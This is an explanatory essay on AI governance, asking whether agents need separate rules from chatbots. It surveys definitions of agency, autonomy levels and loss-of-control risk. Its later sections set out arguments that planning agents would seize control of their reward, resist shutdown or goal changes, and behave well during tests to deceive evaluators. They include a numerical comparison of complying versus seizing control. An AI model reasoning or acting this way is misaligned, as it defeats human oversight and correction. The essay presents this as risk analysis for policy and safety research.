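# Should Future AI Agents Be Governed Differently from Today's Language Models?

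## Language models, agents and the case for two sets of rules

People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether one set is enough. Some would apply stricter rules, up to an outright ban, to future AI agents than to the language models behind today's chatbots. An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal, with limited human supervision. In the 2024 *Science* paper *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proposed banning developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", their term for systems that plan over long periods far better than people do.

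Most general-purpose agents now on sale are language models with extra software around them, so it is much harder to decide where one set of rules should stop and the other begin than the proposal implies.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model is a neural network trained on text. It has layers of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are called "weights". In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and has it predict, at each point, which word fragment comes next. When the prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right fragment more probable. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent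 experts.

To produce text, the finished model repeats the same prediction. Given "The train to Lisbon leaves at", it assigns a probability to every fragment in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each conditional on everything before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

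That formula has no term for truth, helpfulness or any goal. A model fresh from pre-training continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

Developers therefore train the model further using reinforcement learning. They score its outputs and adjust its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers or from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, whereas pre-training favours resemblance to human writing. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which systems trained on people's feedback became better at persuading the people judging them, but their answers were no more accurate. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to get models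 to write out intermediate steps before answering. This uses more computation when the model is run (inference compute) but helps with problems that need several steps.

None of this lets the model do anything except emit text. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on the moral standing of such systems, notes that language models by themselves cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans. Those abilities come from a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. When the model produces text in an agreed format, such as a command to search for flights, the scaffold runs the command and pastes the result into the model's next input. The model then produces another command, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is done or the scaffold stops it.

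People disagree about what makes something an agent, but a rough scale is enough for now. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop that settled on four characteristics of a more agentic system: it pursues more complex goals, operates in more complex environments, plans and adapts independently, and acts directly.

### One trip, two systems

Suppose someone wants a week in Lisbon in May for under $2,000. A plain chatbot writes an itinerary from what its training text contained about geography, transport and food. The person reads it, perhaps notices that a recommended museum is closed on Mondays, and books what still looks good. If the chatbot has invented a hotel, the person finds out when they try to reserve a room.

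An agent gets the same request along with a payment card and permission to use it. The model first outputs a search command, the scaffold runs it and returns a list of flights, and the model selects one. In Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, Silvio Savarese, chief scientist for AI research at the software company Salesforce, said the agent should then remember that the person likes window seats and hotels with a pool and has a peanut allergy, and should try another airline if the best flight is full. After dozens of turns of the loop, the person has a confirmation email and has been charged for the trip. A booking at an invented hotel would probably fail here too, but a booking for a misread date would go through, and the agent might then book dinners and museum tickets around that date.

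At every step the model produced text, as it does in the chatbot. The differences were in what the surrounding software did with that text and whether a person reviewed it before it took effect. The second difference is one of autonomy, which here means how far a system acts without a person approving or correcting each step.

Companies already sell versions of this. *Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent* (Dent, 2026) covered an agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants, and *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* (Rijo, 2026) covered a similar service inside Google's search product. *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (Skift, 2026) found that travel apps inside chatbots can return prices and booking buttons. These apps only partly automate booking, since the person still takes the last step.

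Some rules restrict AI agents but not chatbots. Stoltz (2026), in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, advised travellers on what to do after United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights on customers' behalf. A ban on booking does not stop a chatbot from recommending the same flight.

### Three contrasts that people run together

The phrase "future AI agents, as opposed to today's language models" combines three separate contrasts: present against future, less capable against more capable, and answering against acting. Even in ordinary cases, a system can be future, more capable or able to act without having both of the other traits. The three contrasts look like one because the long-term planning agent that Cohen and colleagues describe has all three traits.

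Booking.com's agent already spends people's money, so a rule that applied only to future systems would miss it. But extending the rule to every system that acts would cover something as minor as making a restaurant reservation.

More capable systems do not necessarily act more. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Each returned a written solution and took no other action, while far weaker systems were filing expense reports. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) base their whole proposal on the distinction between intelligence and agency, which they define as the degree to which a system pursues goals through its own actions. Because they treat the two as separate, a regulator could limit a very capable system to a low level of agency.

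A newer model is not always more capable. In a method called distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student is cheaper and usually weaker than the teacher, but a rule based on release date would treat it more strictly because it is newer.

Anyone arguing for separate rules therefore has to specify whether the problem is what a system is capable of or the fact that it acts. Rules based on capability should also cover a highly capable system that only answers questions, while rules based on acting should already apply to products on sale.

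### What different treatment could consist of

"Treatment" is as loose a word as "agent". Proposals include at least six kinds of measure, and evidence that is sufficient for one may be far from sufficient for another.

- **Prohibition.** Cohen and colleagues would ban the building of a whole class of system and put the resources needed for it under strict control. United's rule prohibits a single use.
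- **Licensing.** A drug company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a medicine, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate before it launches a passenger jet. Some people want to license medical agents as if they were clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports an objection from Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official of that agency: an agent is a product sold for profit, and in one day it can affect more patients than any licensed clinician.
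- **Testing before release.** Boddy and Joseph compare this to crash tests. The developer would have to show that an agent stays controllable, and within a set limit of agency, when testers actively try to push it out.
- **Monitoring.** Holt, in *Chatbot-only governance is over*, recommends human approval gates, monitoring of what the agent executes, and a means of rapid shutdown. All of these operate while the agent is in use.
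- **Liability.** Someone has to answer for the contract an agent signs and then breaks. Senator Mark Warner wants autonomous bots to operate like fiduciaries, who must put a client's interests first, along with a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Insurers could also charge more for agents with more agency.
- **Technical design.** A developer can withhold permissions an agent does not need, or build a system that never acts at all. Boddy and Joseph propose "agency sliders", which would read a model's internal activity for signs of, for instance, persistence towards a goal, and turn it up or down. They have yet to test the idea.

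Regulators can start with a limited monitoring rule and revise it as agents change. They need much stronger evidence to ban development, because they have to identify the dangerous system before anyone has built it.

### Loss of control

The strictest proposals stem from the fear of losing control of AI, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It lists three conditions: the system must be able to undermine control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing could, in principle, set up copies of itself, an opportunity that a customer service chatbot lacks.

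That describes active loss of control, in which the system works around human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions, or such opaque ones, that their oversight becomes a formality. This can happen without an agent. A ministry that approved whatever a chatbot recommended would already have given up much of its control, and special rules for agents would not address that.

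Definitions of loss of control also differ on how severe the failure must be. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, count control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The definition in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that might cover an AI agent that books a trip and adds insurance the user didn't request. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared such definitions, found no consensus, and proposed three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain at a cost. "Strict" loss of control is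 permanent, and their example is human extinction.

Researchers also disagree about whether people would lose control of AI all at once or gradually. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), earlier safety writing mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system crosses. Some later work instead describes a slow erosion of human influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people can lose some control to AI that falls far short of superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. A rule for future systems makes much more sense if control is lost at a threshold than if it erodes slowly.

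### The argument in five premises

Advocates rarely set out the case for separate treatment in full. Put together from their writings, it runs as follows.

1. Agents differ from language models in a way that matters. CSET's example is hacking: a chatbot advises a human intruder, whereas an agent carries out the intrusion. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the *Science* paper, supplies a complication. AI researchers have for decades viewed all their systems as agents, he told Scientific American, "just that some of them are very simple". If so, the difference is one of degree.

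2. The difference creates new dangers. Cohen and colleagues hold that long-term planning gives a system an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, because people might interfere with the plan. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, locates the danger in accumulation: developers can screen out harmful single actions, but nobody can vouch for a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised ones. The experimental evidence is thinner than the theory. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies, on models up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a verdict on the quality of the evidence and not a probability.

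3. Present safeguards do not meet these dangers. A filter that blocks harmful text will pass a long series of harmless-looking steps. Testing has a deeper problem, which CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Berkeley centre where Michael Cohen worked, presents as a dilemma: to learn whether a system would escape human control, testers may have to give it the chance. In a safe imitation of the world, a capable system might recognise the test and behave.

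4. Lawmakers can draw a workable line. They need something to measure, and the candidates include the computation that went into training, the number of steps a system takes without a person, and agency itself. Because a scaffold is ordinary software, an outsider can also turn a model into an agent after its release, so a line around models and a line around agents will enclose different things.

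5. The rules must come before the systems. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the *Science* paper, expects agents to become so valuable that by the time governments see the danger "it might be too late". Against this stands what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma: rules made too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof can leave people exposed.

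The argument can fail in different ways, depending on which premise is false. Someone who rejects only the fifth premise would still support separate rules, but would introduce them later. If the fourth premise is false but the dangers are real, the natural alternative is stricter rules for every capable model, including chatbots. If agents differ from language models only by degree, a sliding scale of duties may fit better than two sets of rules, no matter how serious the risks are at the top of the scale.

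## What makes a system an agent

The premise that agents differ from language models in a way that matters depends on what an agent is, and the field's best-known definition is too broad to help. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through actuators. A robot has cameras and motors. For software, keystrokes and network packets count as percepts, and displaying text on a screen counts as an action. A single function then describes everything the agent does:

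f : P* → A

Here P* is the set of all possible sequences of percepts and A is the set of available actions. Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. This rule specifies an action for every sequence in P*, so it defines the whole function.

A chatbot fits the formula just as well, with the conversation so far as the percept sequence and the next reply as the action. A thermostat fits too, and *Agents Situated in Environments*, from another textbook, counts it as an agent whose designer has built in a preference for a pleasant temperature. Russell and Norvig write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the concept as a tool for analysis, "not an absolute characterization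 that divides the world into agents and non-agents", but a regulator who wants separate rules for agents needs that division.

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) tried to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. They noticed that if input counts as sensing and output counts as acting, every program is an agent. On their stricter definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it will sense later. This excludes a payroll program, which runs once and whose output doesn't normally change its next input. It includes a language model in a scaffold, because each command changes the text that the model receives next, but they admit that it also includes a thermostat.

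Thirty years later, there is still no standard definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. A program that followed a fixed script to complete a task might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

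### Agency by degrees

Many researchers have given up on a yes-or-no answer. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal without anyone specifying how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
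- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period.

Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and the person might not be able to choose which papers it uses.

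Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, takes over directness of impact under the name "efficacy", keeps planning and goal-directedness, and arrives at five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** A system has this minimally if it keeps seeking or maintaining certain states when circumstances change, so that attributing a goal to it helps to predict what it does. At a high level, it represents what outcomes are worth and which actions lead to them, and calculates the best action from both.
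- **Autonomy.** Minimally, the system starts acting without anyone activating it. At a high level, it also learns from its surroundings and can develop goals that its designer did not give it.
- **Efficacy.** A system has none if a person must carry out whatever it proposes. It has low efficacy if it acts under supervision or only in a virtual world, and high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world with no help or monitoring.
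- **Planning.** The system must have learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
- **Intentionality.** This means acting for reasons. Dung's proposal is that beliefs, together with the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, are enough.

Dung does not add the scores up. Taken literally, "system A has more agency than system B" is true only if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one:

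aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aⱼ > bⱼ for some j

If one system ranks higher on planning and another on efficacy, neither has more agency overall. Anyone who wants to limit agency by measuring it would therefore need either a separate limit for each dimension or a defensible way to weigh the dimensions against each other.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) addresses the narrower question of what a system needs before people could lose control of it. The paper names three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning, memory and reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to the system and its freedom to choose among them. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. The paper claims that a system needs all three to be dangerous in this way, and that removing any one would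 therefore avoid most kinds of loss-of-control risk.

All of these accounts support Russell's remark that the difference between agents and other AI systems is one of degree. They all include goals and some ability to affect the world, but they disagree about which systems have goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a language model has no goals immediately after pre-training, because matching the distribution of human text does not favour any state of the world. Dung holds that a sufficiently complex language model has a minimal goal, to predict text accurately, because attributing that goal to the model is the best way to predict its behaviour.

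They also mean different things by autonomy. For Russell and Norvig, a system is autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it has perceived and learned rather than on its designer's knowledge. On Dung's minimal version, a system is autonomous if it starts acting without being prompted. Chan and colleagues treat autonomy as closest to directness of impact and deny that it amounts to agency. Many factory robots, for example, run for long periods without an operator but affect only the thing they are making. A law restricting "autonomous systems" could cover or exempt the same robot, depending on which meaning its drafters intended.

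Researchers also disagree about whether intelligence is part of agency. Bengio and colleagues count it as a component, whereas Boddy and Joseph's proposal depends on keeping the two separate. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since a regulator could restrict affordances under either definition. It matters more when someone reports a single "agency" score, because a more intelligent system with the same goals and permissions would score higher only if the score includes intelligence.

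### Five hard cases

The definitions give the following results for five awkward cases. Their authors state some of these verdicts, and the rest follow from the wording.

| Case | Russell and Norvig | Chan and colleagues | Dung | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent | Direct impact and a goal, but fixed instructions and no planning | Minimal goal, starts unprompted, acts on the physical world, cannot plan | A preference and one affordance, but no intelligence |
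| Chess program | Agent | Chooses its own means and plans ahead, but its impact stops at the board | Has a goal and can plan; low efficacy | Prefers winning; narrow intelligence and few affordances |
| Chatbot whose advice a person always follows | Agent, like any chatbot | Little direct impact, because a person mediates | No efficacy; waits for a prompt | Intelligence and usually goals; affordances unclear |
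| Language model in a scaffold | Agent, as it was without the scaffold | Can be high on all four characteristics | Gains efficacy and more scope for planning | Can have all three components |
| Team of agents | One agent or several | Depends on where one draws the system's boundary | Depends on where one draws the system's boundary | Can have all three even if no member does |

A thermostat scores higher than ChatGPT on two of Dung's dimensions of agency. It has more autonomy because it turns on the heating without a prompt, and more efficacy because nobody has to carry out its suggestion. These scores are reasonable as a description, but thermostats are harmless, so acting directly on the world can't by itself make an agent dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also require intelligence, and they rightly exclude the thermostat because it lacks it.

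A chess program is harder to dismiss as an agent, because it plays better than any human, plans many moves ahead and has a clear goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who analyse agency in terms of cause and effect, note that the Go program AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently than humans do but has far fewer options to choose from. Such programs are safe because they know little and can do little outside the game. This is decent evidence that a system can pursue a goal strongly without being very dangerous, at least if it is narrow.

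These accounts are hardest to apply when a user does whatever a chatbot suggests. Suppose the traveller to Lisbon books every flight and hotel that the chatbot names. The traveller ends up with the same bookings that an agent would have made, yet *The AI Agent Index* (2025), like CSET, separates harm that passes through a person from harm that a system does directly. The traveller can refuse a suggestion, but this offers little protection if they never do. Dung concedes that a system with no autonomy or efficacy might still cause massive harm by deceiving the people it talks to. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues point out that a system that could persuade a dictator would be able to use the dictator's powers. How much a chatbot can do therefore depends partly on who uses it.

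The graded accounts agree about the model with the scaffold, and they improve on the textbook definition, under which the model is an agent with or without it. Bengio and colleagues explain why even a model trained only to predict text can pursue a goal when scaffolded. The scaffold puts the goal into the input, and the model produces what a person with that goal would presumably have written next.

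When a system works as a team, it can be unclear whether to count the whole team or each member as the system. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a 1990s program that looked after a computer's files. It had separate parts for wandering through the file system, compressing files, backing them up, and putting the program to sleep when the computer was busy. Each part sensed and acted for itself, so they counted Sumpy as both one agent and several. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) also allow that an organised group can be an agent in its own right.

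Removing one component from a model may not be enough to prevent a dangerous agent, because another model can supply the missing part. A developer could give one model a long-term goal but no tools, and give another model tools but no goal beyond carrying out the next instruction. Each might pass an inspection by itself, but once connected, they would have everything that Bengio and colleagues say a dangerous agent needs. An inspector would therefore have to examine the whole system, including any parts that other companies run.

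### The classifier that plays chess

Bengio and colleagues explain goal-directedness by contrasting a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which sorts its inputs into categories. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for giving high probability to the labels that occur in the data. Ideally, the trained classifier gives accurate probabilities and has no preference about how the world turns out. Bengio and colleagues add that it would have a preference if its developers gave one category twice as much weight as another. Chai and Railton note that people do not usually consider classifiers agents, because they only predict and categorise.

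By the same reasoning, a classifier trained to grade chess moves by quality has no goal. But if someone adds a few lines of code that always play the top-graded move, the resulting system plays chess and tries to win. The model itself has not changed, but its outputs are now used as moves instead of classifications. If that is enough to turn a non-agent into an agent, inspecting the model alone cannot determine whether it is an agent.

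Bengio and colleagues partly accept this. They warn that a user could turn even their proposed non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers.

But the objection doesn't show that the two chess systems are the same. Suppose the person moving the pieces refuses to sacrifice a queen. The classifier will still grade a brilliant queen sacrifice as the best move, because its training rewarded only agreement with the labels. A model trained on the results of games played through this person would tend to adapt to this refusal by learning to recommend moves the person will accept. If it could also write explanations, it might learn to describe the sacrifice in whatever way persuades the person to play it.

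MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation of this kind as the most important part of agency. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because water makes the grass green. If his grass needed less water, he would water it less. One can test whether a system pursues a goal by changing the consequences of its actions, giving it a chance to adapt, and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. The move-grader plus its few lines of code can win at chess and still fail such a test when the obstacle is a stubborn human. But the line between agents and other systems is blurry here too. Chan and colleagues cite research in which simple predictive algorithms, depending on how their developers trained them, could shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

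The objection therefore shows that models cannot be sharply divided into agentic and non-agentic, but training on labels still differs from training on results.

### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) argues that developers choose how autonomous an agent is. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes this from capability and agency. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it would have high autonomy if it processed calculations in the background without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

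Their five levels are named after the user's role. To show that the choice is independent of capability, they keep the model, the tools and the request fixed (a research report on generative AI) and change only how the user takes part:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests searches, summarises documents or completes code on demand.
2. **Collaborator.** Both of them plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over at any time.
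3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

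Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, at level 2 and the coding agent Devin at level 4, based on public releases up to June 2025. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, has adopted these levels, with more rigorous controls at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool or moving the agent to a different environment could invalidate the certificate. This suits the hard cases well, because the certificate applies to a particular combination of model, tools and environment rather than to the model alone.

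It's less clear that the levels correspond to risk. Feng and colleagues conclude that a level 5 agent that can earn money alone poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. They also worry about users who stop paying attention and approve everything. And they allow the "user" to be another AI, so an agent could be at level 1, under the constant direction of a second agent, with no person involved. A regulator concerned with human control would have to follow the chain of users until it reached a human.

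Results on the proposed test would also depend on the agent's capability. Evaluators would give the agent tasks with a user on standby and find the least user involvement it needs to succeed. A weak agent designed to run alone would need more help, so it might receive a lower autonomy level than its design warrants.

### If agency lies in the deployment

If agency comes mostly from the scaffold, the permissions and the supervision, a law should not classify the models themselves as "language models" or "agents", because the same weights could answer questions in one office and transfer money in another. The duties would fall more naturally on whoever connects the model to tools. That might be a bank with a large compliance department or a hobbyist, and the original developer may know nothing about either. But deployers can also remove what they have added, so a company could make an agent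 safer by revoking its ability to make payments.

Timaite and Castelle go further in *Agents without Agency*, drawing on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings, rather than a property of a model. They criticise Chan and colleagues for treating agency as something that can increase, and they suspect that talk of agents helps companies shift blame onto software. Chan and colleagues had tried to prevent that use of their work by separating agency from responsibility and comparing developers to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm.

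The worry about blame is a good reason for liability law not to accept "the agent did it" as a defense, but it is a weaker objection to rules about specific components. An auditor can check whether a person must approve a payment before the money moves, even if the auditor and the user disagree about calling the software an agent.

Training can build goal-pursuit into the model itself, which is the better reply to the deployment view. Bengio and colleagues say that instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically give a language model the goal-directedness that pre-training did not. They also describe a toy experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin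 and went to the end anyway. The agent had acquired this unintended goal from training, not from an instruction or a scaffold.

The experiment shows that training can instil an unintended goal, but because that agent was a small game-player, it doesn't show how often this happens in language models. It still suggests what a regulator should ask before anyone deploys a model: whether its developers rewarded it for matching text or for results, how long its tasks were, and how much its score depended on how the world responded to its outputs. The more a model's training resembles the chess games played through a stubborn human, the less reassuring it is that the model is currently used in a chat window.

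The first premise therefore holds only in a modified form. Systems differ in what their training rewarded and in what their deployment lets them do, and both differences matter for control, but they do not make agents and language models two kinds of system. Rules can limit what a deployed system may do fairly easily, since a company can revoke a permission as soon as it sees a problem. A problematic goal in the weights is harder to correct, because developers have to discover it before they can try to train it out.

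## The argument that capable planning agents would resist control and could not be safely tested

A goal trained into a system's weights is much more worrying if it gives the system a reason to stop people from interfering. In their *Science* paper, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue that capable planning agents would have such a reason, and that developers could not safely test whether an agent would act on it. The second and third premises of the case for separate rules depend largely on this argument.

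### From reward to resistance

The argument starts with reinforcement learning agents, which choose actions to maximise a numerical reward. People supply the reward, so they can also withhold it. Cohen and colleagues write that this gives an advanced system a strong incentive to "take humans out of the loop" if it has the opportunity.

Cohen set out the underlying assumptions in a 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US policy organisation. They come from an earlier paper that he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne:

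1. The agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can, and it checks them against what it observes.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with the physical process that delivers the reward.
4. Experimenting with that process is not extremely costly.
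5. Some course of action open to the agent would probably succeed in taking control away from people.

The third assumption is the least obvious. Suppose people reward an agent by typing a high number into a computer whenever it does good work. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that good work brings reward and the hypothesis that a high number in the computer brings reward. Their predictions differ only if the number rises without good work. An agent that wants reward has a reason to find out which hypothesis is right, and the second is right if its reward is the number in the computer.

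Once the agent controls its reward, it can set the reward to the maximum. After that, it can only improve the probability that nothing interrupts its control. Cohen points out that the risk of interruption never reaches zero and that the agent can always reduce it a little by spending more energy. He therefore thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect, even if the agent had no hostility toward people.

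He also summarises the argument in two sentences, saying that advanced reinforcement learners are likely to be extremely good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising expected reward requires eliminating threats to it. He admits that this is "not quite careful enough", but says that the longer argument supports it. He does not predict in either version that anyone will build such an agent.

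### An illustration with numbers

In an illustrative example with made-up numbers, an agent receives a reward of 1 a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that people end the reward for good. On the first day, the agent can either comply from then on or try to seize control. Seizing control works half the time, and the agent then receives 1 every day with no further risk. If it fails, the agent gets nothing.

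Let T be the number of days the agent cares about, q the daily chance that people end the reward, and p the chance that seizing control works. The expected totals are:

Comply: (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)ᵀ = ((1 − q)/q) · (1 − (1 − q)ᵀ)

Seize control: p · T

Over 10 days, complying is worth about 9.5 and seizing control is worth 5. Over 1,000 days, complying is worth about 99, because people will almost certainly have ended the reward long before the last day, while seizing control is worth 500. Seizing control becomes the better choice at 158 days. The agent has the same reward and abilities in both cases and differs only in the length of time it cares about.

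The other numbers matter too:

| Case | Comply | Seize control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 9.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 days | 99 | 500 |
| 1,000 days, but a 0.1% daily chance that people end the reward | 632 | 500 |
| 1,000 days, but seizing control works 5% of the time | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 days, but each day's reward counts 10% less than the day before | 9.1 | 5 |

An agent that discounts the future by just over 1% a day would comply, no matter how many days it had. People could also make compliance more attractive by interfering less often, but they would then give up some of the control they wanted to keep.

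The chance of success depends on the world as well as on the agent. In the interview, Cohen said people might build a world in which escaping control takes more intelligence, or "sleepwalk" into one where a system barely smarter than people could do so. Better computer security would weaken the incentive even if nobody changed the agent. But with 1,000 days at stake, security would have to push the chance of success below about 10% to remove the incentive.

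Cohen has proposed a design that instead shortens the period over which an agent seeks reward. In his "Boxed Myopic AI", an agent works with a person inside a sealed room, and its lifetime is divided into episodes. It is designed to maximise only the reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. The agent might be able to predict how its advice would affect the outside world, but nothing that happens there could change that reward. Cohen thinks people could build such an agent, but he concedes that it couldn't interact quickly with the economy, so businesses would have a reason to prefer agents without the box.

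### Agents with no reward to protect

Many possible agents have a goal but no reward signal. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to them by defining a long-term planning agent as one that makes plans and ranks one above another if it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. The Center for AI Policy interview quotes this definition.

A planner might have the goal of maximising a shipping company's market share over twenty years. It receives no reward that anyone could withhold, but the company's directors could switch it off or change its goal. In either case, it should expect the company's market share to be lower at the end of the twenty years. A plan that prevents the directors from doing either therefore scores higher, other things being equal. The calculation is the same as before, with progress towards the goal in place of reward.

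The extension covers many more systems, but its conclusion is weaker. A planner would have no reason to resist if, for instance, its overriding goal was to leave its operators free to switch it off. Cohen accepts this, saying that inferring harm directly from the definition would be "invalid" and that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent". But he claims that nobody knows how to reliably build such an agent, or how to recognise one.

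### The testing dilemma

The most direct way to test whether an agent would escape human control is to give it the chance. A real chance could cause the disaster the test was meant to prevent, and a fake one is informative only if the agent believes it is real. An agent that realises it must pass a test before release has a strong incentive to behave well during the test.

An agent's best plan can include good behaviour even when there is no test. Suppose the agent in the example expects its chance of seizing control to rise from 50% to 90% after ten days. Trying to seize control now is worth 500, while complying for ten days and then trying is worth about 815, even allowing for the chance that people end its reward in the meantime. During those ten days, nobody could distinguish this agent from a loyal one by watching what it does. Osogami similarly points out that an agent could behave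 harmlessly until it is already in use.

A little probability theory shows how much a passed test is worth. Let d be the chance, before the test, that a system is dangerous. Suppose that a safe system always passes and that a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test, which it does with probability r. Then:

P(dangerous | passed) = d · r / (d · r + 1 − d)

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, safe systems always pass a safety test, and dangerous ones pass only if they recognise it as a test. If a dangerous system has a 20% chance of recognising the test, passing reduces the chance of danger to 2.2%, which is a useful result. If it has a 90% chance, passing reduces the chance of danger only to 9.1%. Passing twenty different tests would reduce it to 1.3%, but only if the system's chance of recognising each test was independent of the others. A dangerous system that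 used the same clue to recognise all twenty would pass them all or none, and the figure would stay at 9.1%.

Cohen expects that deceiving agents during tests "might work until it doesn't". Researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years correctly showing that a simulated escape exposes the dangerous agents they studied, and those findings could still be irrelevant to the first agent that saw through the simulation.

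### Whether models recognise tests

This was mostly a prediction when Cohen and colleagues published their paper in 2024. Researchers have since measured how well language models distinguish tests from real use, an ability they call evaluation awareness.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. They asked nine leading models whether each transcript came from an evaluation and scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

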